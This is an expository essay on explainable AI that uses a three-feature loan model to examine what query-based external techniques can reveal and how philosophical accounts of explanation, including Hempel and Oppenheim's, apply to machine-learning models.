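# Explaining black-box models with external tools: what counts as an explanation of inputs and outputs

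## Models seen only through inputs and outputs

A black-box model is a machine-learning system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose inner workings are hidden from them or too complicated to follow. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) lists spam filters, card-fraud detection, search engines, credit scoring and decisions on loans and insurance among the places where this opacity matters. The field that tries to explain these systems' answers is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Christoph Molnar, in the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dates its rapid growth to around 2015. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces its standing as a formal research enterprise to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

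Much of the field's work consists of external techniques, which are procedures separate from the model that explain it, usually by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. A model that such techniques can explain counts as explainable, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. On the usual account, an explanation is a statement of how the model's outputs relate to its inputs.

### A model as a function

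Here, a model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a map from a feature space to a target space. A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as an applicant's age, and an input is a list with one value for each feature. The target space holds the possible answers, which may be labels ("approve", "refuse") or numbers. A separate procedure, the learner, produces *f* from past cases with known answers. External techniques study *f* after training, rather than the learner.

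Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features, which record whether the applicant has a stable job (*J*), a clean payment record (*P*) and a home of their own (*H*). Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model approves a loan when *P* = 1 and at least one of *J* and *H* is 1, so *f*(*J*, *P*, *H*) = *P* × max(*J*, *H*). There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, so the whole function fits in a table.

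| *J* (stable job) | *P* (clean payment record) | *H* (home ownership) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |

Very different machinery could produce this table. A program might test the payment record first and stop there if it is bad. It might look each applicant up in a stored list of eight cases, or it might be a neural network with thousands of weights that happens to give these eight answers. All of them compute the same function, and no experiment with inputs and outputs alone could tell them apart. (Timing the answers might, but a running time is not part of *f*.)

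### Two senses of "black box"

A lender's customers do not have the table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two possible reasons. The owner may keep the model secret, or the model may be too complicated for any human to understand.

Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. She cites evidence that COMPAS is proprietary but not complicated. Large neural networks are the usual example of complexity. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, and following each one would not help a person understand the prediction. Anthropic can inspect every number inside its Claude language models, but its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page for its interpretability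 research, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Rudin points out that when a model is published but complicated, we at least know which variables it uses and its general form. When a model is secret, we may not know the variables, and the owner may not let us query it. Secrecy also gives owners a reason to add complexity, because outsiders can reconstruct a very simple model from its outputs. For example, an outsider could reconstruct the loan model with eight queries.

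Some models are black boxes in both senses, and then removing the secrecy does not help much. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient, and the customer asked why. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a trade secret does not as a rule justify refusing such a request. A company that pleads secrecy must give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. But the court also held that communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a statement about inputs and outputs.

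Burrell adds technical illiteracy to secrecy and complexity as a source of opacity, since code that a programmer reads easily may mean nothing to the person whose loan depends on it. Afroogh and colleagues go further and treat all opacity as relative to the observer. The same model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where it is used, or to the public, and each group would be missing something different. On this view "black box" describes a relation between a model and an observer, which seems right. The formula *P* × max(*J*, *H*) would be a black box to an applicant who received only a letter of refusal, though it isn't one to a reader of this page.

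External techniques mostly ignore these differences. Molnar writes that such techniques disregard the model's internals and use only the changes in its output when its inputs change. The same procedure therefore works on a secret model and on an incomprehensible one, provided that someone can give the model inputs and see its outputs.

### What queries can reveal

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system with them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the activity of particular neurons. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and other information about how developers built and deployed the model.

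Black-box access is thus the weakest form of access to a trained model, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that auditors should always have at least this much. Even this access allows tests that would not work on people. The paper contrasts a model with a firm whose human staff do the hiring. An auditor can easily give a model the same CV fifty times, changing one line each time, but could not expect fifty independent verdicts from a manager shown the same candidate that often. Each of the model's answers also shows how the system itself behaves, while a manager's account of a past decision may not show how it was really made.

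Suppose an outsider sends the loan model the input (*J*, *P*, *H*) = (0, 1, 0) and then (1, 1, 0). The outputs are 0 and 1. Only the job differs, so for an applicant with a clean record and no home, having a stable job determines the output. The outsider then tries (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both give 0, so for an applicant with a bad record and no home, having a stable job makes no difference.

After these four queries, the outsider has seen four of the table's eight rows. The rule "approve when *P* and *J* both hold" fits all four, but the model also approves a home owner with a clean record and no stable job. The queries missed this case because they all had *H* = 0. Each of the four unseen rows could hold either answer, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the observations. Casper and colleagues note more generally that black-box results depend on how the evaluator designs the inputs and can therefore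 mislead.

Four more queries would fix the problem in this example, but real models have too many possible inputs to test them all. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS. If each were a plain yes or no, there would be 2¹³⁰ possible inputs, roughly 1.4 × 10³⁹, and trying them all at a billion queries a second would take more than 10²² years. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test cases do not trigger, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave badly. Queries also test only the system as a whole, so if the owner has put a filter before or after the model, an outsider cannot study the model and the filter separately.

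Guidotti and colleagues name two further restrictions, and note that the literature has little on either. First, the outsider may be unable to query the model and have only a fixed set of past decisions. If every home owner who ever applied for a loan also had a stable job, then the mistaken rule "*P* and *J*" fits all the lender's records, and studying them further won't reveal the mistake. Second, the outsider may not know all the features. Someone unaware that the model takes home ownership into account would see it refuse one applicant with a clean record and no stable job, and approve another with the same description. The model would look arbitrary to them even though it always follows its rule.

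### One decision or all of them

A refused applicant who asks about one decision needs a local explanation, which covers a single input or inputs close to it. A regulator may want to know how the lender treats everybody, which takes a global explanation of the model's behaviour over all inputs. Molnar also mentions regional explanations, which fall between the two because they apply a global method to a subset of the data, such as home owners only.

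Global statements can hold for every input or describe average behaviour, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. "The model approves nobody without a clean payment record" holds for every input, so it also holds for any particular applicant. Many global methods, however, describe averages. In the loan table, two of the four inputs with a stable job lead to approval, against one of the four without, so on average a stable job raises the approval rate from 25% to 50%. This average is correct, but the job changes the output for only one of the four possible combinations of *P* and *H*, a clean record without a home, where it turns a rejection into an approval. The average also depends on counting all eight rows equally, although some will be more common than others among real applicants. If nearly everyone with a clean record owned a home, the job would hardly affect the approval rate.

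### The model and the world

All the statements so far describe the model, not whether people pay back their loans, which is what the model is meant to predict. Rudin notes that "explanation", as the field uses the word, refers to an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Molnar describes a chain in which data record part of the world, a model learns from the data, and an interpretation method is applied to the model. The model determines whether an explanation at the end of that chain is correct. For example, "The model refuses applicants who have a clean record but neither job nor home" is true because of the third row of the table, and it would still be true if every such applicant were certain to repay.

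Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a full and valid explanation of a model can be entirely specious with regard to the real world. This mismatch can make the explanation useful, because it can reveal a flaw that testing missed. Molnar describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data. "It answered *wolf* because there was snow" correctly explains the classifier's output, even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and the explanation would be useful to anyone planning to use the classifier in summer.

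Some of the claims people care about most need facts about both the model and the population it is applied to. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. The program had no information on ethnicity, yet it lowered the chances of ethnic minorities by using surnames and places of birth. Queries could have shown that the program marked down certain surnames, but finding out which groups of people have those surnames would have required data about the population.

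### Which truths explain?

The loan model refuses the applicant with input (1, 0, 1), who has a stable job, a home and a bad payment record. Once we have the whole table, there is nothing left to discover about the model, and we can make many true statements about it. The model refuses five of the eight possible inputs. It refuses everyone with a bad payment record. It would have approved this applicant had the record been clean, and would still have refused had the applicant been a tenant. A stable job doubles the approval rate on average. The output equals *P* × max(*J*, *H*). We could also present the table itself, which contains all of this. Some of these statements look like answers to an applicant who asks "why?" and others look beside the point. All of them are accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which ones explain the decision.

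## What makes a model explainable by outside tools

An explainable model can be defined as one that external techniques can explain, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. The closest published counterpart to this definition is in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of models that process networks of linked items. The survey calls a model interpretable if the model itself gives people an understandable account of its predictions, as a decision tree does. An explainable model is still a black box, but people could potentially understand its predictions with *post hoc* techniques, which are applied after training.

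The survey's wording is slightly narrower because it covers only black boxes, while the words "even if" also include readable models. Anyone can follow the loan formula *P* × max(*J*, *H*), and a tool that queries the lender's model could explain it too.

### Explainable and explained

Under this definition, a model is explainable if it can be explained, even if nobody has explained it yet. Some authors use the word only for models that people are already working to explain. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), for example, uses it for models for which people have adopted additional explanation techniques. By that usage, the lender's model would become explainable when somebody first ran a tool on it, even though the model itself would not have changed.

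Merry and colleagues distinguish a model's explainability from its "explainedness", which is how far the work of explaining it has progressed. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if an accurate explanation exists that the audience can understand and that meets the purpose.

To measure this, they draw the model as a graph of operations and attach annotations to its parts. Each annotation is a claim about what a part does, with evidence that the claim is true. A complete explanation needs valid annotations for all the parts (structural coverage) and for every way the parts combine (compositional coverage), up to the whole model. In the loan formula, one annotation could say that max(*J*, *H*) is 1 when the applicant has a job or a home, and another could cover the payment record *P*. These two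 annotations don't explain how the model combines the two numbers. If it multiplies them, a bad record always means refusal, but if it takes the larger one, a home owner with a bad record gets the loan.

Merry and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Their explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. In the annotation for age, for example, they write that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8%. PREDICT is therefore both explainable and explained, at least for their intended readers, academics with experience of predictive models.

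The test requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only query the model could not apply it. Its use of "there exists" is also hard to pin down. Merry and colleagues consider a small neural network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The network has 336 connections, which form 2³³⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, and nothing in the design indicates which of these have a function that anyone could describe. They conclude that dense networks are not inherently explainable, but their argument only shows that an exhaustive search for an explanation would be infeasible. An explanation might still exist, and they say elsewhere in the paper that meeting their criterion is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be explainable.

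### What has the capacity?

If an explanation only had to exist, the definition would exclude almost nothing, because any model with finitely many possible inputs has a complete table of inputs and outputs, even if that table is hopelessly long, as it is for COMPAS. "Can produce" has to mean that some technique could deliver the explanation with a reasonable amount of effort.

Explainability depends on the available tools as well as on the model. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, count a system as explainable if people can understand it with the help of explanations, and add that some models may remain incomprehensible even with the best current efforts. They suggest either simplifying the model or improving the explanation techniques. Better techniques would make a model explainable without changing its weights. Solubility is similar,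 because salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in oil, so calling a substance "soluble" is incomplete without naming the solvent. Zhong (2026) goes further in *GFGE*, a proposed framework for generating explanations, and defines explainability as a capacity to construct and communicate an account. That capacity seems to belong to whoever does the explaining.

Whether a tool can explain a model also depends on what counts as an explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) treats an explanation as a simple model that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of the inputs. To make this precise, we have to choose the region *R*, the maximum number of conditions *k* and the maximum error *ε*. A model *f* is then explainable by a technique *T* if *T* can find a rule with at most *k* conditions that disagrees with *f* on at most a share *ε*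 of the inputs in *R*.

In the loan model, these settings determine whether a simple rule counts as an explanation. The one-condition rule "approve when the payment record is clean" agrees with the model on seven of the eight inputs. It fails only for (0, 1, 0), the applicant with a clean record but neither job nor home. The rule is enough to explain the model if we tolerate an error of 1/8, but no one-condition rule is enough if we tolerate no error. If we ask only about home owners, the payment-record rule is exact.

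The right settings depend on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender ever approves people with bad records can rely on the one-condition rule, because it makes no errors about those people. The rule is useless to the applicant (0, 1, 0), because its only error is to describe that applicant as approved. "This model is explainable" therefore leaves out the purpose and the tools, and two people who disagree about it may have different ones in mind. Whether the claim must also mention an audience depends on whether somebody has to understand an explanation for it to count as one.

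### Other uses of the word

Zhong finds three positions on how explainability relates to interpretability. The first treats interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, so models with transparent mechanisms can explain their outputs by default. The second, for which Zhong cites only one work, holds that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The third treats the two words as synonyms. For example, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) describe a difference between the terms in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but then say they will use them interchangeably.

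Other authors define explainability differently. An earlier survey with the same main title, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), describes interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. A model that only returns answers while an outsider probes it would hardly count as explainable under this definition. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, uses "explainability" to mean the methods for creating explanations, which are useful for readable models too. For instance, reading a formula does not immediately tell you which small change to an input would alter the output.

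The definition here conflicts most sharply with a proposal from physics. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns its scientific content. In their view, a physicist explains a model by first interpreting some part or behaviour of it and then connecting that interpretation to existing knowledge of the domain. They conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist, whereas the definition here is meant to pick out exactly those models.

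Much of this conflict is about terminology, though. Gambhir and colleagues count the ability to describe roughly how a model's outputs relate to its inputs as part of interpretability, and they accept that probing a model can provide some of this even if its mechanism remains opaque. What they call a partial interpretation is much the same as what others call an explanation by an external technique. The remaining disagreement is about what else an explanation needs. For a physicist, "the output rises with the square of this input" explains little until it matches something known about the physical system. A loan applicant who wants to know why the model refused her has no such theory to compare it with, and a true statement about the model may be all she needs.

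Official definitions of explainability also differ. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, define it in their technical specification TS 6254 as a property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. An earlier ISO definition, which the technology trade association ITI (2022) repeats, described it as the system's property "to express important factors" influencing its results. The newer definition adds an audience, and it fits outside tools better because it doesn't require the system to express anything itself.

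The US standards agency NIST uses the terms in yet another way. According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, NIST's framework calls a system explainable if one can explain the mechanisms underlying its operation, and interpretable if one can explain its outputs in relation to its purpose. If a lender can tell every applicant which changes would have led to approval but doesn't know how its neural network reaches its decisions, its model is explainable by the definition here and may well be by the ISO/IEC one, but not by NIST's. A company's promise of "explainable AI" therefore means little unless the company says which definition it is using.

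### Explanations that come too cheaply

Any definition that relies on the word "explanation" risks including too much or too little. A printout of a neural network's weights and the rules for combining them determines the output for every input. If that printout counts as a statement of how outputs relate to inputs, then every model is explainable and the definition doesn't distinguish between models.

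Very few functions have an explanation that is both short and exact. With ten yes/no features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions with a yes/no output. Even if explanations can be up to 1,000 bits long, almost as long as the full table of outputs, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. Each describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2²³, or about 8 million, has an exact explanation of that length. The models people train are not random picks from all possible functions, and many may be much more regular than most functions, but a given model is not guaranteed to have a short, exact explanation.

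Some authors think an exact explanation would defeat its purpose. Leblanc lists as one of the field's problems that explanations are "necessarily wrong", and cites Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would no longer be needed. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue that if a second model is completely faithful to the first, the first is no longer a black box.

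An explanation can match a model exactly and still be simpler than it. If a network with thousands of weights computes *P* × max(*J*, *H*), the formula is the same function but far easier to read, and someone who had only the network would learn a great deal from it. An explanation can also be exact without being complete. "The model refuses everyone with a bad payment record" is true for four of the eight inputs and doesn't cover the other four. It is harder to decide whether a simpler substitute for the whole model can be inaccurate and still count as an explanation.

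An explanation can be short and true but still uninformative. Merry and colleagues imagine a regression model that multiplies each of 10,000 features by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The statement "All 10,000 features combine additively" is short and exactly true, and it provides the annotation their test needs for compositional coverage, but we learn from it only that the model is linear. They call such an explanation vacuous and exclude it by appealing to the audience and the purpose.

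### What an explanation rules out

Another way to exclude empty explanations doesn't refer to an audience's understanding. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation rules out anything that the prediction alone left possible. They start from a class of functions 𝓕, which represents what the recipient already knows about the model. Learning the output for one input *x*₀ leaves the functions in 𝓕 that give that output. The explanation then leaves only those functions that would also have received the same explanation. If this second set is smaller than the first, the explanation is non-trivial.

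The refused applicant (1, 0, 1) has a job, a home and a bad payment record. If she knows only that the model uses three yes/no features, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, and 128 of them are consistent with her refusal.

| What she is told | Functions left |
|---|---|
| "The model refused you" | 128 |
| "With a clean record it would have approved you" | 64 |
| "It refuses everyone with a bad record" | 16 |
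| The complete table | 1 |

The first statement is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out no possible function. Günther and colleagues use a tautology of this kind to show that faithfulness alone is too weak a requirement. The last row shows the limit of their own test. A printout of the weights would also leave a single function, so it would pass the test despite merely reproducing the whole model. To exclude such explanations, we still need a limit on length or a reader to judge them.

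Being non-trivial is a low bar when inputs are continuous, because an explanation might exclude only functions that behave oddly at one exact point. Günther and colleagues therefore add a stronger notion. Draw a random sample of inputs and consider all the patterns of outputs that the model might give on it. An explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, it makes at least one of these patterns impossible. (The first version of the paper instead compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The newer notion is easier to satisfy, so a proof that an explanation fails it is a stronger result.)

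They then prove when each of four popular kinds of explanation of a single decision is informative. The results assume numerical features with a continuous distribution. Several concern decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no tests to the features. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if all we know is that the model is | Informative if we know that the model is |
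|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly) | a differentiable function, even one that stays very close to a linear one | linear, or a function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP (scores that divide the output among the features) | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (conditions under which the output stays the same in a stated share of cases) | a tree of any depth, if the share is below 100% | a tree of limited depth, or any tree if the share is 100% |
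| Counterfactual (another input that gets a different output) | a tree of any depth, or a continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or any tree or continuous function if no closer input gets a different output |

The proofs of the negative results all show that some function can match both the explanation and any possible outputs on a finite sample of other inputs. For gradients, take any function that fits the known output and the sample. We can bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of *x*₀ until it has the required gradient there, without changing its values on the sample. The gradient therefore rules out no pattern of outputs on those inputs. The same approach works for SHAP scores, even though they depend on the function's values far from *x*₀. They depend only on its overall average and on its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*₀, and a deep enough tree can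 fit the sample with boxes so small that they avoid all such inputs. Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of explanations of the same sort remains uninformative, provided, in the case of anchors, that the anchors do not overlap.

Counterfactuals make the problem easiest to see. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns €2,000 a month, and the lender tells her that it would have approved her at €2,400. She will assume that €2,450 would also be enough. But if the model may be a tree of any depth, it could approve €2,400 and refuse both €2,399 and €2,401. Günther and colleagues show this happening in a random forest (a model that combines many trees), where the output changes back after a slight move away from the counterfactual.

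The original title claims a little more than the theorems establish. Anchors that hold in 100% of cases and the closest possible counterfactuals are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees, because each describes a region of inputs rather than a single point. A later version of the paper has the more cautious title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* An outsider can make little use of these exceptions, however. Günther and colleagues note that practical methods search for a close counterfactual without any guarantee that it is the closest. A finite number of queries couldn't provide that guarantee either, because an unrestricted model might behave differently somewhere between the points already tried.

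The negative results also use a demanding standard, which counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. But an applicant who thinks a lender's model very likely treats similar incomes alike learns something from a single counterfactual. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, along with text and language models. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when a developer is looking for bugs. They object to high-stakes uses, and doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

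The positive results are weak for a different reason, which is that an explanation counts as informative if it excludes anything at all on a sample of any size. For trees of depth *K*, the proofs use samples of more than 2^*K* inputs, which is over a billion when *K* is 30. Knowing that a tree has at most 30 levels may therefore make an explanation informative without making it very useful. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they leave open how much information a recipient needs.

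Their remedy is to add to the explanation either a guarantee that it holds in a whole neighbourhood of the input or a fact about how simple or stable the model is. If the lender could promise that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, the applicant would know that €2,450 or any larger sum is enough, as long as nothing else about her changes. An outside tool could find the figure of €2,400 with a few queries, but it could not establish the promise that way. The promise would have to come from someone who had inspected the model or had built it to behave like that.

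## An explanation as a statement about inputs and outputs

If an explanation is a statement of how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, it must be either true or false. For example, "The loan model refuses everyone with a bad payment record" is true, but "The loan model refuses everyone without a home" is false because the model approves the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has a stable job, a clean record and no home.

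Many explanation tools return something other than a statement, such as a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image by how much they mattered for the classification, or a list with one number for each feature. Neither is true or false until somebody says how to read it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about the simple models that some tools fit to imitate a black box. Mittelstadt regards these models, which people often call explanations, as tools from which we can derive explanatory statements. Such statements can be verbal, quantitative or visual, so a graph with labelled axes would count.

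### When numbers become a statement

Merry and colleagues argue that many things people call explanations don't qualify, including feature attributions, which score the importance of each feature. These scores can be evidence for a hypothesis about what the model does, but they are not themselves a hypothesis. Merry and colleagues give the example of a patient who can understand the hypothesis that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist can check the clinical trials that support it. On this view, a list of scores is like the trial data without the hypothesis.

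One reply is that we get the hypothesis by reading the numbers in a fixed way. Suppose a tool examines the loan model and returns 0.25 for the job, 0.75 for the payment record and 0.25 for the home. We can read this list in three ways.

| Reading of the numbers | Is the list then true? |
|---|---|
| Each number is the approval rate among inputs with the feature, minus the rate among inputs without it | Yes. A clean record raises the rate from 0% to 75%, and a job or a home raises it from 25% to 50% |
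| Adding up the numbers for the features an applicant has gives the output | No. For (1, 1, 1) the sum is 1.25, but the output is 1 |
| Each number is how much the output for (1, 0, 1) would change if that feature changed | No. The correct numbers are 0, 1 and 0 |

If the tool's documentation specifies the first reading, every list the tool returns is a hypothesis about the model, which anyone could check in this case with eight queries. The reply therefore answers the complaint that attributions contain no claims.

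Merry and colleagues also complain that attributions show which features matter but not how the model uses them, and a fixed reading doesn't solve this problem. A second lender's model might approve everyone with a clean record, as well as everyone who has both a job and a home. On the first reading, it gets exactly the same three numbers as the original model, yet it would approve the applicant (1, 0, 1), whom the original refuses. Because the list of numbers is true of both models, it can't be enough to explain why the original refused her.

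### Deducing an output from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed the account of explanation that shaped most of the later debate in the philosophy of science. They divide an explanation into an *explanandum*, the sentence that describes what we want to explain, and an *explanans*, the sentences that do the explaining. (Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, uses "explanandum" for the event as well as for the sentence.)

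One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little, then rises quickly. The explanans includes particular facts, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and general laws, such as that mercury expands more than glass when heated. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, so its level drops. Then the mercury warms, and because it expands more than the glass, its level rises. Given the facts and laws, the mercury had to drop and then rise.

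Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The explanans is true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account. In the loan example, the law is "The model refuses everyone with a bad payment record" and the particular fact is "This applicant has a bad payment record". Together, they imply that the model refuses her.

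Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence in the fourth condition, but they chose to require truth. If strong evidence were enough, an account could be a correct explanation at first and stop being one when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct. This is a strict standard for anyone who studies a model through queries. The rule "approve when *P* and *J* both hold" fitted the outsider's first four queries, but it is false, so by this standard it explains nothing.

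They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An adequate explanans would have let us predict the event if we had known it in time. An outsider can therefore test a proposed explanation by using it to predict the output for an untried input.

The second condition raises the question of what a law is. Hempel and Oppenheim imagine a basket that happens to contain only red apples. "Every apple in the basket is red" is true and general, but it doesn't explain why any one of them is red. They suggest that a fundamental law must not refer to a particular object, such as this basket. Rules about the loan model refer to a particular object, the model, but Hempel and Oppenheim also allow derivative laws, which mention a particular object but follow from more basic laws. A law about free fall on the moon is an example. A rule about a model may count as a derivative law,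 since it follows from the program and from how computers work.

Another, more practical difference between the model and the basket is that the model would refuse any new applicant with a bad record, whereas a green apple would not turn red if we put it in the basket. Statements about a lender's past decisions can be more like the statement about the apples, since they may hold only because of who happened to apply.

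Hempel later added an account for laws that give only probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a streptococcus infection. If patients who take penicillin very probably recover, and Jones took penicillin, then we can explain Jones's recovery by showing that it was to be expected. If the probability of recovery were below one half, the fact that Jones took penicillin would not explain the recovery on this account.

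Someone might know only that three of the four inputs with a clean record lead to approval. If the four are equally common, a clean record makes approval 75% likely, which may be enough to explain why the model approved (1, 1, 0). But the same information gives the refusal of (0, 1, 0) a probability of only 25%, so on Hempel's account it doesn't explain that refusal. The model always refuses this input, and the 25% arises only because this information leaves out the job and the home.

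### A mammogram classifier

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that accounts like Hempel's apply to neural networks as they do to anything else in science. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue density: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The network's developers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, including 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. The network agreed with the expert assessment in 77% of test cases, or 87% when the only choice was between dense and non-dense.

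Erasmus and colleagues would explain deductively why the network put an image in a certain category by listing the network's connections and all their weights, the rule for choosing the most probable category, and the numbers that encode the image. Anyone with enough time could calculate the output from these premises, so the classification follows from them logically.

The statistical explanation that Erasmus and colleagues give answers a different question, namely why the network's classifications are usually accurate. The training procedure supplies the statistical laws and the training images supply the facts, and together they make it probable that the network agrees with the experts. This explanation goes beyond the relationship between inputs and outputs because it compares the outputs with the experts' judgement. Erasmus and colleagues also apply two accounts that explain by describing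 causes and mechanisms.

They conclude that complexity never makes a network less explainable. If we replace one premise with a thousand that together imply it, the deduction is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. In their view, when people complain that accurate networks are hard to explain, the problem is that the explanations are hard to understand.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this use of "explainable" stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which suggests that the task is not trivial. They want to understand the model, and do not seem to already have an explanation that they merely want to make clearer.

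The deduction from the weights is also impossible for anyone who can only query the network. An outsider can still follow Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern by using a law about inputs and outputs instead of the weights. The loan model is small enough to show whether meeting their conditions is sufficient for an explanation.

### The full table

Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant (1, 0, 1) a table of all eight inputs and their outputs. The sixth row shows that the model refuses anyone who has a job, a bad record and a home. She has these features, so her refusal follows. The table is true and testable, and the deduction needs it. If we accept rules about a model as laws, the table meets all four conditions.

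If she suspected that a clerk had singled her out, she would learn from the table that the model treats everyone with the same three features alike. But if she then asked why the model refuses such people, the only direct answer she could find in the table would be the sixth row again, which is what she wanted explained.

Hempel and Oppenheim noticed this problem with laws of nature. We can combine Kepler's laws of planetary motion with Boyle's law about gases into one stronger law and deduce Kepler's laws from it, but they call this a pointless "explanation" of Kepler's laws by themselves. Deducing Kepler's laws from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation does explain them, because Newton's laws are more comprehensive. Hempel and Oppenheim had no general criterion for telling the two cases apart. In the loan table, the other seven rows are like Boyle's law, because they are true but the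 deduction of the sixth row doesn't use them.

We can't solve the problem by banning every explanation that contains part of what it explains. Hempel and Oppenheim show that any explanation of a single event does this if it needs a particular fact as a premise. Take the law "The model refuses everyone with a bad record" and the fact "She has a bad record". The conclusion, "The model refused her", is logically equivalent to the following two claims together:

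- She has a bad record, or the model refused her.
- She has a clean record, or the model refused her.

The first claim follows from the fact alone, and the second from the law alone. So the fact already contains part of the conclusion, even though the explanation seems good. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that there may be no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and did not try to draw one.

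The table suggests that the law in an explanation should cover more than the kind of case we are asking about. For example, "The model refuses everyone with a bad record" covers four rows, so it can explain why the model refuses people with the features in the sixth row.

Räz (2024) is more favourable to complete descriptions, arguing in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that if a model is simple enough, describing the whole function fully explains why somebody received a certain output. This is plausible for a table of eight rows, because the applicant could compare the rows and notice that a bad record always leads to refusal. But she would then have found the general pattern herself, and the lender would only have given her the data.

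### The same facts in fewer words

The rule "approve when *P* and (*J* or *H*)" gives the same eight outputs as the table. We can deduce the same things from both, so requiring that the output follow from true premises gives us no reason to prefer either.

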